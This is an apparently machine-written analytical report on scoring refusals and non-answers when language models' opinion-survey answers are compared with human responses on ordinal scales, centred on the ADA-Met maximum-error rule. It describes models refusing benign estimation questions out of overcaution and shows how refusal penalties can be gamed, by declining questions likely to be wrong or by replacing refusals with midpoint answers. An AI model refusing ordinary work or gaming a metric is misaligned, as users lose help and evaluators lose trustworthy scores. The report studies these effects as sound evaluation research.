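# Scoring refusals and irrelevant answers as the maximum error on ordinal scales

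## Ordinal scales, distance scores and the kinds of non-answer

To find out whose views a language model reflects, researchers usually give it opinion-poll questions with fixed answer options and compare its answers with people's. Most of these questions use an ordinal scale, which is a set of ordered options, such as strongly disagree to strongly agree. The order lets an evaluator work out how far apart two answers are, as well as whether they match.

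An evaluator can't measure a distance on the scale when the model refuses to answer, talks about something else or writes a reply that the evaluator's software can't read. Some evaluators record the largest error the scale allows, which this report calls the maximum-error rule. Others drop the question, fill in a neutral answer or count non-answers separately. The choice can change which model looks closest to people.

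### Counting steps

In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what portion of people probably agree with each of 400 "rules of thumb", short moral statements such as "It is good to be patient". The options, coded 0 to 4, are A (under 1%), B (5%–25%), C (50%), D (75%–90%) and E (over 90%). In general, a scale with K options has the codes 0 to K−1. Each model's answer is compared with a human reference answer, which here is the option that the rule's 50 annotators chose most often, or the average of any tied options.

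The simplest score would be accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the reference answer. But if people say B, accuracy gives zero both to a model that answers A, which is only slightly off, and to a model that answers E, which reports near-universal agreement where people see very little. Ties make this worse. If people split evenly between B and C, the reference answer is 1.5, which no option can match, so B counts as just as wrong as E.

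Absolute distance fixes this by counting scale steps. If m is the code of the model's answer and r the code of the reference answer, the distance is d = |m − r|. The average of d over all questions is the mean absolute error, and lower is better. Here are two invented models on three questions:

| Question | Reference answer | Model X | Distance | Model Y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (1) | B (1) | 0 | B (1) | 0 |
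| 2 | D (3) | C (2) | 1 | A (0) | 3 |
| 3 | E (4) | D (3) | 1 | A (0) | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 0.67 | | 2.33 |

Models X and Y both have an accuracy of one in three, but X is never more than one step off, while Y is far off twice. Scoring errors by their distance is an old idea in machine learning. *Classification of Ordinal Data* calls losses that grow with the difference between classes the more natural choice for ordered classes, at least "in the absence of better information". *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports mean absolute error alongside accuracy because distant mistakes matter more than adjacent ones.

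Reporting a mean absolute error means accepting, as a working convention, that all steps on the scale are the same size, which order alone does not guarantee. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) makes this objection, citing the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 measurement theory, under which intervals on an ordinal scale carry no meaning. On the rule-of-thumb scale, going by the middle of each range, the step from A to B covers about 15 percentage points and the step from B to C covers 35, yet each adds one to the error. On agreement scales, nobody can calculate the gap. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, point out that "strongly agree" and "agree" may be closer together than "agree" and "disagree", or further apart, and that this can vary by question, so they fit a statistical model that estimates the steps.

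A single reference answer also doesn't show how divided people are. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the share of survey respondents who chose each option with the probability that the model gives it. The paper uses the earth mover's distance, also known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the mass moved times the number of steps it moves. If half of people say A, half say B, and the model puts everything on C, then half the mass has to move two steps and half has to move one, for a distance of 1.5. When people and the model each choose a single option, the distance is the number of steps between them. The maximum is again K−1, so dividing by K−1 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. Many of the survey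 questions also offered "Refused", which has no place in the order. The paper leaves it out of the distance and compares refusal rates separately.

### Ways of not answering

A non-answer is any output that an evaluator cannot place on the scale. The most obvious kind is a refusal, where the model declines to choose. When Galarnyk and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1-405B how many people agree that it's okay to have an abortion, it replied "I can't answer that." More strangely, the same model would not estimate agreement with "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations", saying that the information could facilitate sexual activity between adults and minors.

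An irrelevant answer responds without addressing the question or its options. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the scale runs from "never or seldom" to "very often" and the reply talks about having made progress toward success in life. They also list many format failures, which are outputs that may contain an answer but that software cannot read. One reply was "4. very often" on a scale where "very often" is number 5. Another was "often", which could mean either 4 or 5. People can't always settle these cases either. Stroligo and colleagues concede that one could defend either accepting or rejecting "(3)" as a match for "3. sometimes".

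Both-sides answers that endorse nothing are the hardest to classify. A typical one would explain only that some people see abortion as a matter of bodily autonomy and others as the taking of a life. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and counted such replies as refusals. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position, because the system was presenting balance as its own view. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) instead gives a roughly balanced reply a 3 on a five-point scale and counts a reply as a refusal only when the system won't engage with the topic. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Swedish election issues, the middle category also includes unclear replies.

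Part of this disagreement comes from the task. A balanced draft is reasonable when somebody wants help with writing, but less so when somebody has asked for a view and pressed for it twice, as Timoneda's scripted users did. Still, the label matters a great deal. Google's Gemma refused all 900 times on abortion by Timoneda's definition. Its replies to the opening question were long accounts of both sides, and a rubric that scores balance as the midpoint would count those as valid neutral answers. Wachter and colleagues, drawing on research with human respondents, argue that a middle option differs from an option not to answer, and they give "prefer not to answer" its own category.

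The definition also affects how common refusals seem to be. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write political passages and found explicit refusals in roughly 1% of outputs (790 of about 74,000). On abortion, five of Timoneda's six systems refused 76% to 100% of the time. The definition surely explains some of this gap, but not all of it, because writing a passage on request is a different task from giving one's own view.

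### How evaluators find non-answers

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals: searching for key phrases, running a classifier trained for the task, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge.

Phrase matching looks for strings such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It raises few false alarms but can miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. Human annotators considered 94 of the replies refusals. The list caught 53 of these and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language, and it wrongly flagged only four replies. The method did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), agreeing with human labels on 90% of replies, so its accuracy depends heavily on how the models being tested phrase their replies. Amayuelas and colleagues wrote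 a separate phrase list for each language and checked every hit by hand. This check removes false alarms but can't recover refusals the list missed.

Matching can also identify which option the model chose. The matcher that Stroligo and colleagues built splits each option into words and numbers, counts how many of them appear in the reply, and returns "none" if nothing matches or two options tie. It was right on 96% of replies to a five-point psychological questionnaire, 90% on school science questions and 74% on a harder set with up to ten options, ahead of all four trained classifiers in the main comparison. But the matcher can count a refusal that happens to contain the word "sometimes" as a choice of "3. sometimes".

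Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and cope better with indirect wording. On the 200 replies above, one of them caught 92.6% of the refusals but raised somewhat more false alarms. High overall accuracy can also hide a classifier's failure to detect non-answers. Three of the classifiers that Stroligo and colleagues tested returned "none" only when their probabilities were spread widely enough across the options, and on two of the three datasets they missed every non-answer. Their accuracy on the science questions was still 86% to 88%, because only 3% of the replies there were non-answers.

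Model judges read the whole reply against written instructions. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies when it judged whether a model had complied. Its instructions were to go by what the reply delivered, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or do the reverse. The detector in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), mostly a model judge, disagreed with people on 16 of 100 replies. In 13 of these it mistook an answer for an abstention, usually because the reply hedged a lot before giving a definite answer.

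Using two judges helps, but the evaluator must then decide what to do when they disagree. Timoneda's two judges agreed 93.9% of the time. The main analysis dropped the remaining answers, adding to those already missing, though the main results held under either judge alone. Disagreement between human annotators also limits how reliable these labels can be. The two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on about 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals.

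### Estimates and opinions

How much a non-answer matters depends on what the question asked for. The rule-of-thumb questions ask for an estimate of what other people think. A model can estimate how many people accept abortion without having its own view on it, and its answer can be checked against the annotators' answers. The annotators were estimating too, so the reference answer is the common perception, not a head count. A model that refuses such a question withholds information it could have given without taking sides. It seems fair to call that a failure, even if the cause is an overcautious filter and not ignorance.

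Questions about the model's own opinion are different. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) note that value questions have no correct answer, so accuracy doesn't apply to them. Developers also have reasons to make their systems decline such questions. According to Timoneda, the press can report a direct answer on abortion as the company's position, and a system that agrees with each user tells different people different things. Declining avoids both problems but makes the system less helpful. The experiment suggests that these refusals come from policy rather than inability, since Anthropic's Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion and 1% of the time on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

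A distance score is hard to apply to a system trained to state no view, because there may be no hidden answer some number of steps from the public's. On the other hand, Santurkar and colleagues hold that any response to a subjective question, even a refusal, encodes an opinion and can affect the user. Refusals are also not always even-handed. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. In the writing tasks of Amayuelas and colleagues, the models declined to argue against a policy or cause almost three times as often as they declined to argue for it. So even where withholding an opinion is legitimate, an evaluator can't treat the missing answers as random.

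The prompt can also change what type of question a survey item is. "Should abortion be legal?" is a request for an opinion. Telling the model to answer as a Democrat would, one of the ways Santurkar and colleagues steered their models, makes it a request to estimate what a group thinks, and declining becomes harder to defend.

### What to do with the gap

When an answer is missing, the evaluator still has to produce a score. One option is to count every non-answer as an error of c scale steps. Galarnyk and colleagues do this in their ADA-Met metric with c = 4, the maximum on their scale. A simpler option is to exclude non-answers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) averages one model's ratings over only the runs that returned a number, although the model refused 6 of 20 times in one round, and acknowledges that this understates the model's reluctance.

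Other evaluators substitute a value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) scores absent values as neutral, and Shen and colleagues spread an unreadable reply equally over all the options. The remaining approach is to report non-answers separately, as Wang and colleagues do with the share of outputs they could not map to a valid label. The share of non-answers can be large. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), where models rated severity from 1 to 10, as few as 55% of some models' replies had a readable rating.

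Adding a Model Z to the earlier table shows how much the score depends on the treatment of refusals. Z answers the first two questions exactly as Model X did, with distances of 0 and 1, and refuses the third, where the reference answer is E. Charging four steps for the refusal gives Z a mean absolute error of 1.67, and scoring it as the midpoint, C, gives 1.0. Excluding it gives 0.5, which is better than Model X's 0.67, although X differs from Z only in having answered the third question, to within one step. Reporting refusals separately gives the same 0.5 alongside the coverage (the share of questions with a valid answer), which is two thirds, and leaves the reader to decide whether Z or X is closer to people.

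## How the maximum-error rule works and the reasons given for it

The four-step penalty that raised Model Z's mean absolute error to 1.67 comes from the Absolute Distance Alignment Metric (ADA-Met), which Galarnyk and colleagues introduced in February 2025. They state the maximum-error rule clearly and give two reasons for it. Both are decent reasons to penalize a non-answer, but neither explains why the penalty should be four steps.

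### ADA-Met

The rules of thumb come from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of social norms that US crowd workers labelled between November 2019 and May 2020. Most of its 292,000 rules have a single annotator, but Galarnyk and colleagues used the 400 that have 50 annotators each, drawn from a pool of 100 people. These rules come in equal parts from a Reddit forum for confessions, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, short everyday stories, and the advice column *Dear Abby*.

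The researchers tested each of the 11 models on every rule with three prompts. One listed only the five answer options, another also described each option (C, for example, was a controversial belief that divides people), and the third put the descriptions in a table. The models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran them all on two days in August 2024. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the scoring problem is the same for any model that sometimes refuses.

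ADA-Met is a mean absolute error with a fixed penalty for non-answers. The distance between a model answer m and a reference answer r is |m − r|, as before, but a refusal or an irrelevant answer counts as 4. This penalty appears only in an appendix. It applied almost entirely to refusals, since the researchers counted just two irrelevant answers. Most of the refusals came from two of the Llama models.

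### The comparison with accuracy

Galarnyk and colleagues first argue that a non-answer resembles a wrong answer under accuracy. Accuracy penalizes every wrong answer equally, but ADA-Met has four possible penalties, since a wrong answer can be one, two, three or four steps off. The analogy implies that a refusal should be penalized like a wrong answer, but it gives no reason to choose the four-step penalty over the one-step penalty.

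The analogy works better when the score is accuracy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models predict how individual people answered US and international surveys. They exclude invalid and refused outputs, but also report a bound that counts each one as a failed prediction. Each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, so they don't have to choose how far off a refusal is.

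Galarnyk and colleagues also say that non-answers represent "the furthest possible deviation from any valid response", which is their reason for scoring them as four steps wrong rather than just wrong. On a five-option scale, though, a valid answer can be four steps off only if the reference answer is at one end. If the options are numbered 0 to 4 and the reference answer is r, the largest error a valid answer could have is the larger of r and 4 − r. The table compares this item maximum with two smaller penalties.

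| Reference answer | Item maximum | Average wrong answer | Uniform random guess | Maximum-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B (1) | 3 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 4 |
| C (2) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| D (3) | 3 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 4 |
| E (4) | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4 |

Unless the reference answer is A or E, a refusal scores worse than any answer the model could have given. The gap is widest at C, where the worst answers have an error of two steps and a refusal has an error of four. Ties don't change much, since the largest error an answer can have is still only 2.5 steps when the reference answer is 1.5. On any scale with an odd number of options, when the reference answer is in the middle, the maximum-error rule assigns a refusal twice the largest error an answer could have.

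Suppose the annotators' most common estimate for "It's okay to have an abortion" was 50%. An answer that under 1% of people agree is two steps off, while "I can't answer that" gets the maximum error of four. It's hard to see why the refusal should count as twice as far from people's answers when it only leaves the user uninformed and the other answer badly misinforms them about public opinion.

The random guess is a useful yardstick because it also contains no information about what people think. A model that picks each option with probability one fifth has, for a reference answer of B, an expected error of (1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.4. The maximum-error rule charges twice the cost of a guess when the reference answer is A or E, and more than three times the cost when it is C. If reference answers were spread evenly over the five options, a guess would cost 1.6 steps on average and the item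 maximum would be 3.2. (Always answering C would do better still, at 1.2.)

An evaluator who wants a worst-case penalty could score a refusal as the largest error possible on that item, which is easy to compute because the reference answer is already known. This would still be harsh, but a refusal would never score worse than the worst possible answer.

### A "complete lack of alignment"

The other reason Galarnyk and colleagues give is that the maximum distance reflects the model's "complete lack of alignment with the human choices". That description fits a model that answers A where people say E, because its claim about people is as wrong as the scale allows, but a refusal contains no such claim.

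One of the refused rules was "It's wrong to want to kill yourself". Llama 3.1-405B replied that it couldn't give an answer that might promote or normalise suicide, and supplied a helpline number. This reply is useless as an estimate of public opinion. But if most annotators chose E, the maximum-error rule gives it the same score as a claim that almost nobody thinks suicidal wishes are wrong, even though the reply made no such claim.

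Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Veto* that, on 29 sensitive survey questions, models' internal answer distributions when refusing were slightly closer to human data than the answers they gave freely. The average scores were 0.718 and 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the largest distance on the scale. On a five-option scale, 0.718 would put the withheld answers about 1.1 steps from the human data, while the maximum-error rule puts them 4 steps away. The difference between the two averages is small and didn't carry over to a wider set of 222 questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that withheld answers are closer to human data than freely given ones, but it does count against assuming that they are as far away as possible.

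The rule is easier to defend if "alignment" instead means doing what the human annotators did. Galarnyk and colleagues point out that people labelled the whole dataset, so anyone who wants to use models as annotators needs to know which items the models won't label. By this standard, a refusal is a complete failure to do the job, but whether it is the worst kind of failure depends on what happens next. A research team can spot a missing label and ask a person to fill it in, but may not notice a wrong one, so a refusal could easily do less harm than an answer three steps off.

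### How refusals enter the average

Any fixed refusal cost splits the mean absolute error into two parts. If s is the share of questions with a non-answer, e is the average error on the questions the model answered, and c is the refusal cost, then:

mean absolute error = (1 − s) × e + s × c

For Model Z this gives (2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 4) = 1.67, and four fifths of that comes from a single refusal.

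Under this formula, even a small share of refusals can change a ranking. Suppose Model P has an error of 0.6 on the questions it answers, while Model Q answers everything with an error of 0.8. P falls behind Q once its refusal share s exceeds (0.8 − 0.6) / (c − 0.6). With c = 4, that threshold is 5.9%. If a refusal instead counts as an error of 1.6, the average error of a random guess, P can refuse up to 20% of the questions before it falls behind.

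Very different models can also get the same total. A score of 1.0 could come from a model that answers every question and is one step off on average, or from one that refuses one question in seven and is half a step off on average when it answers. Someone choosing between the two would probably want to know which is which, and the combined score doesn't show that.

The two parts aren't fully independent either. Refusing a question removes it from e, so a model that refuses the questions it would have got most wrong gets a lower e. A higher c offsets this, which is one reason to penalise refusals.

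### Comparing groups and comparing models

Galarnyk and colleagues also compared each model with the annotators of a particular age, income or gender. The size of the refusal penalty, c, does not affect the differences between groups' scores, because a model answers each rule once and the researchers compare that same answer with each group's reference answer. If the model refuses ten rules, every group's total includes the same 10 × c, and subtracting one group's score from another's removes it.

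In the example below, Model P refuses 10 of 100 rules. On the other 90, its average error is 0.6 against younger annotators and 0.8 against older ones. Model Q refuses none, and its average errors are 0.8 and 1.0, respectively.

| Model and refusal cost | Error against younger annotators | Error against older annotators | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, c = 4 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| P, c = 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
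| Q, any c | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

P is closer to younger annotators by 0.18 whether a refusal counts as an error of 4 or 1.6. Dropping the refused rules would widen the gap to 0.20 but not change the order of the groups. When models are compared, the refusal penalty doesn't cancel out, because P and Q refuse different numbers of rules. Against younger annotators, P scores worse than Q if a refusal counts as 4 and better if it counts as 1.6.

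The main demographic finding in the ADA-Met paper is that nine of the 11 models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and eight were closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000. This finding doesn't depend on maximum-error scoring. Any other fixed penalty would give the same result, provided each group has a reference answer for every rule. ADA-Met divides by each group's own number of rules, so a group with missing answers could have a different share of refusals. The paper's other headline result, that Snowflake's Arctic and Llama 3.1-405B agreed best with people under the table prompt, could change with a different penalty.

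A constant penalty has an advantage over the item maximum because it treats a refusal the same way for every group of annotators. If younger annotators mostly chose C on a rule where the model refused to answer, and older ones mostly chose E, the item maximum would count the refusal as an error of two steps for the younger group and four for the older group. The model would then look closer to younger people, although it gave no answer.

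The group comparison is still incomplete despite the cancellation. If a model refuses the rules on which young and old disagree most, the remaining rules will understate how much closer it is to one group than to the other, and no constant value of c can correct this.

### Refusals as the lowest grade

A related practice is to give refusals a score in the grading rubric. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) tested whether models could predict how 14 historical figures responded to situations described in their autobiographies. Five language models judged each prediction against a passage Gulaya had held back. On their rubric, predicting the specific outcome earns the top score of 5, a wrong prediction earns 2, and a reply that "refuses or [is] off-base" earns the lowest score of 1.

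Scoring on a rubric avoids the problem with the item maximum. In ADA-Met the reference answer's position on the scale changes from question to question, but on a rubric the best possible reply always gets the top grade and a bad enough one can always get the bottom grade. A refusal therefore can't score worse than every possible answer. It still ranks below an ordinary wrong prediction, but that ranking is a judgement about what users need and doesn't follow from the scale.

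The judges didn't always apply the rubric. Gulaya searched for phrases such as "I cannot confirm" and checked 192 refusals about the figures the model knew least about. The judges' average grade was between 1.0 and 1.5 for 82.8% of these refusals, but 9.4% (18 refusals) got 2 or more, and six of those got at least 3. Refusals tended to earn extra credit when they recited related facts or named the missing information. The mean grade for all 192 was 1.27, so a refusal scored about 3.7 grades below a perfect answer, not the intended 4.

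The shortfall of 0.3 matters mainly because its size differs between models. Using a broader list of phrases, Gulaya found that refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.38, with 14.3% scoring 2 or above, while those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.62, with 26.3% scoring 2 or above. Sonnet's refusals often described some plausible behaviour before disclaiming it, and the judges seem to have graded the description. That may be partly fair, since such a reply does contain a tentative prediction. But c is then no longer a constant, and a model can reduce its penalty for refusing by writing a longer refusal.

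The lowest grade can also be too harsh. One question asked how Elizabeth Keckley, a 19th-century American memoirist, explained her decision not to visit her mother's grave. In the held-back passage, Keckley writes that she "offered no explanation". Given retrieved facts about her, the model guessed at a motive and scored 3.4. When Gulaya added a description of Keckley's reasoning that stressed documented evidence, the model declined to invent a motive and scored 1.0. Gulaya argues that declining was closer to what Keckley herself did. The rubric could not reward this because it gives a principled refusal the same grade as an off-base guess.

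*RefusalBench* (2025) first separates the questions a model should answer from those it should refuse. Refusing an unanswerable question can count as correct. In one of its two test sets, wrongly refusing an answerable question scores 0, while actual answers score 1 to 5. This is stricter than the maximum-error rule because a refusal scores below even the worst answer, but it applies only to answerable questions.

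### Milder charges

Other evaluators penalise non-answers without assigning the maximum error. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models' ratings with human ratings on 20 datasets. They replaced each invalid response with a random draw from the relevant set of annotations so that every model had the same number of ratings. A refusal therefore scores roughly the same as a guess. They scored graded ratings by correlation, which random values move towards zero, whereas a true maximum-error rule would move it towards −1.

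Random replacement, however, hides refusals among bad answers. Bavaresco and colleagues found particularly few valid responses on toxicity and safety datasets, where agreement with people was also among the lowest. A low score there can come from bad judgments, random ratings that replaced refusals, or both. They limit the problem in their main results table by including only models with at least 98% valid responses.

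*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can forecast the training runs of other language models, drops invalid answers from its main scores. A robustness check instead scores each invalid or missing answer as if the model had repeated the last value it saw. This seems a sensible penalty, because anyone could make that naive forecast without a model, so a non-answer gets the same error the user would get by falling back on it. The penalty is lenient towards forecasts removed for being absurd, as their own errors were usually larger. When non-answers are common, the score mostly reflects the naive forecast, as it would for one small Qwen model that gave no readable forecast on 80% of requests.

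The same paper illustrates why evaluators should examine format failures before penalizing them. A strict format check rejected 735 of Claude Opus 5's answers only because the reasoning field was missing or malformed, although the forecasts themselves were fine. Under a maximum-error rule, this check would have given 735 usable answers the worst possible score.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with two options per question, is more lenient. It excludes refusals, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the question's most common response. If an evaluator replaced refusals in ADA-Met with the annotators' most common answer, refusing would carry no penalty.

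Something close to the maximum-error rule can also apply when the survey respondent, rather than the model, gives no usable answer. The soft metric in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a model partial credit for answering close to the respondent's answer on an ordinal scale. When the respondent said "don't know", the metric reverts to plain accuracy, so every answer on the scale gets zero. As in ADA-Met, the reason is that "don't know" has no position from which to count steps. But a model that picks the middle option then gets the same score as one that picks an extreme, and distance scores were supposed to prevent that loss of information.

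## What each refusal cost rewards: answering, guessing or staying silent

If non-answers carry no penalty, a model can improve its average error by declining the questions it would get wrong. This is the best argument for penalizing them in some way. Suppose a model answers ten questions on a five-point scale. Four answers match the reference answer, three are one step off, two are two steps off and one is three steps off. The errors add up to ten steps, so the mean absolute error is 1.0. The table shows what happens if the same model declines some of the questions.

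| Strategy | Non-answers excluded | c = 1.6 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Declines the three worst | 0.43 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Answers only the four it gets right | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.40 |

With exclusion, declining three questions cuts the model's error by more than half, and declining six gives it a perfect score, although none of its answers has improved. Dropping a question helps whenever its error is above the current average, and each drop lowers that average, so the next-worst question becomes worth dropping. At the extreme, this favours a model that answers only the question it is most confident about. A fixed penalty c for each refusal prevents this. At c = 1.6, the model lowers its error by declining the three worst questions but raises it by also declining those where its answer is one step off. At c = 4, it can't lower its error by declining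 any question.

A real model can't see the reference answers, so it has to decline the questions it expects to do badly on. There is some evidence that models can do this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained mainly according to its confidence, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. But declining a lot doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are good. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude 3 Sonnet left 75% unanswered and was right on only 23% of the rest, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% unanswered and was right on 44% of the rest (Ravikumar, *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026).

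Users have their own reason to want a penalty. Someone who needs to know how many people accept abortion can't use "I can't answer that" and has to look elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers often model this as a penalty for abstaining. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, studies systems that abstain for a fixed penalty or pass hard cases to an expert, with a penalty that can reflect the computing power the expert needs or the quality of its work. For a research team that uses a model to label social norms, a refusal costs roughly as much as paying a person to label the item. There's no reason to expect that cost to match the maximum error of K−1 scale steps.

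### The most a sensible answer can cost

The opposite problem appears when the charge is too high. Before it answers, a model has some belief about where the reference answer lies, which gives each code r a probability p(r). If it answers m, its expected distance is:

D(m) = sum over r of p(r) × |m − r|

A refusal receives the same penalty, c, wherever the reference answer lies, so the model does better on average by answering whenever the smallest expected distance D(m) is below c. The answer that minimizes D(m) is the median of the model's probability distribution over the reference answer, the point with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it.

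The smallest expected error is never above (K−1)/2, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible reference answers. Picking the lowest option gives a distance of r, and picking the highest gives K−1−r. These distances always add up to K−1, so their expected values do too, and at least one of those expected values can't be more than half of K−1. When K is odd, picking the middle option also keeps the actual error within (K−1)/2, because no reference answer is farther away than that. No single option does this when K is even, but the limit on the expected error still holds.

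On a five-point scale, the limit is 2. Answering C is never more than two steps off, so any c above 2 makes refusing a question worse than answering C. The maximum-error rule sets c to 4. On a scale with K points, it sets c to K−1, which is twice the limit of (K−1)/2.

The next table shows what a model should do at three refusal costs, depending on what it believes.

| Belief about the reference answer | Best answer | Expected error | c = 1 | c = 1.6 | c = 4 |
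|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly B | B | 0 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| B or C, equally likely | B or C | 0.5 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| All five equally likely | C | 1.2 | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A or E, equally likely | Any | 2.0 | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |

If a model has no information about the correct answer, as in the third row, answering C gives an expected error of 1.2. Refusing improves its expected score only if c, the error assigned to a refusal, is below 1.2. But c can't be too low either, because a model that refuses every question scores exactly c. If the models in a comparison are typically 0.6 steps off and c is 0.5, a model that never answers would come first. In that comparison, setting c between 0.6 and 1.2 would reward models both for answering when they have some information and for refusing when they have none.

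Scoring a refusal as the largest error possible on that item is milder than the maximum-error rule, but it doesn't restore the incentive to admit ignorance. On a five-point scale, answering C, the midpoint, always gives an error two steps smaller than refusing, wherever the reference answer lies. Scoring a refusal as the average error of a random guess on that item doesn't help either, since a model can do at least as well by choosing an answer itself.

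A developer could exploit this with one line of code. Model P, which refused 10% of the rules and was 0.6 steps off on the rest, scored 0.94 under the maximum-error rule. If the developer replaces every refusal with C, the error falls to 0.74 or less, although the model has learned nothing. With the same change in the experiment by Galarnyk and colleagues, Llama 3.1-405B's answer would have been that half of people think it's normal for married couples to have sexual relations. If nearly everyone agrees with that rule, the answer is absurd, but it adds only half as much error as the refusal.

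Pressure to answer can also help users. A model that leans towards D minimises its expected error by saying D, which tells a user who wants an estimate more than a refusal would. But when a model answers C, which on the rule-of-thumb scale means that people are evenly divided, a reader can't tell whether it has grounds for that answer or is avoiding a penalty.

### Chow's rule

Comparing the expected error with a fixed penalty is the ordinal version of a much older rule for classifiers, which sort items into categories. Mao traces it to C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 examined the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. In Chow's setting, every error has the same penalty. If that penalty is 1 and the penalty for abstaining is c, the classifier should abstain when its chance of being wrong is greater than c.

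Under this rule too, abstaining can beat guessing only if the refusal penalty is below a limit. With five categories, the most likely one has a probability of at least one fifth, so the best guess is wrong at most 80% of the time. The limit is therefore 0.8, or 80% of the penalty for an error. On a five-point ordinal scale scored by distance, the limit is 2 steps out of a possible 4, or 50%. It is lower because a middle answer is never more than 2 steps off, whereas accuracy scoring counts a near miss as fully wrong.

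### Do models already favour the middle?

Training models to score well under the maximum-error rule would probably make them give more middle answers. Two 2026 studies suggest that models already favor middle answers on some tasks, though neither examined refusal penalties.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had commercial models score clock drawings, which are used as a quick screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the test set had about 100 drawings for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of those that should have scored 5. Overall, 34.0% of its scores erred toward the centre of the scale, compared with 25.6% for a vision model trained on clock drawings.

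Some of this comes from the scale. A rater can only misjudge a 0 upwards and a 5 downwards, so a less accurate rater will make more errors towards the centre even without a preference for it. GPT-5 was the less accurate of the two, with a mean absolute error of 0.67 against 0.52. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 could assign the top score but withheld it from drawings that deserved it, but it may instead have been unable to tell a 4 from a 5.

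The tendency was hard to remove with prompts. When the researchers showed 30 scored examples to GPT-5, it recognised 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%, but only 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. They also removed the medical language, in case GPT-5 was being cautious about diagnosis, and its accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%. A six-level scale has no middle option, so the study is evidence that models avoid the ends of a scale, which isn't quite the same as choosing the midpoint.

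The other study used scales with a midpoint. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five models to rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news on 16 scales. Depending on the scale, the models put 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle third, compared with 19% for the human labels.

That large gap comes from a poor comparison. The human labels describe whether the outlet leans left or right, not whether the sentence does, and a right-leaning outlet publishes plenty of neutral sentences. The prompt also told the models to use the midpoint when the evidence was mixed, unclear or absent. When the same models rated the sentiment of film reviews, they used the middle somewhat less often than people did. Jo and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to expect models to choose the middle on political questions, but not to expect them to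 prefer it in general.

Neither study shows that refusal penalties caused any of this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models pick up human raters' dislike of extreme scores when developers train them on human preferences, but they didn't test the idea.

### The argument about hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

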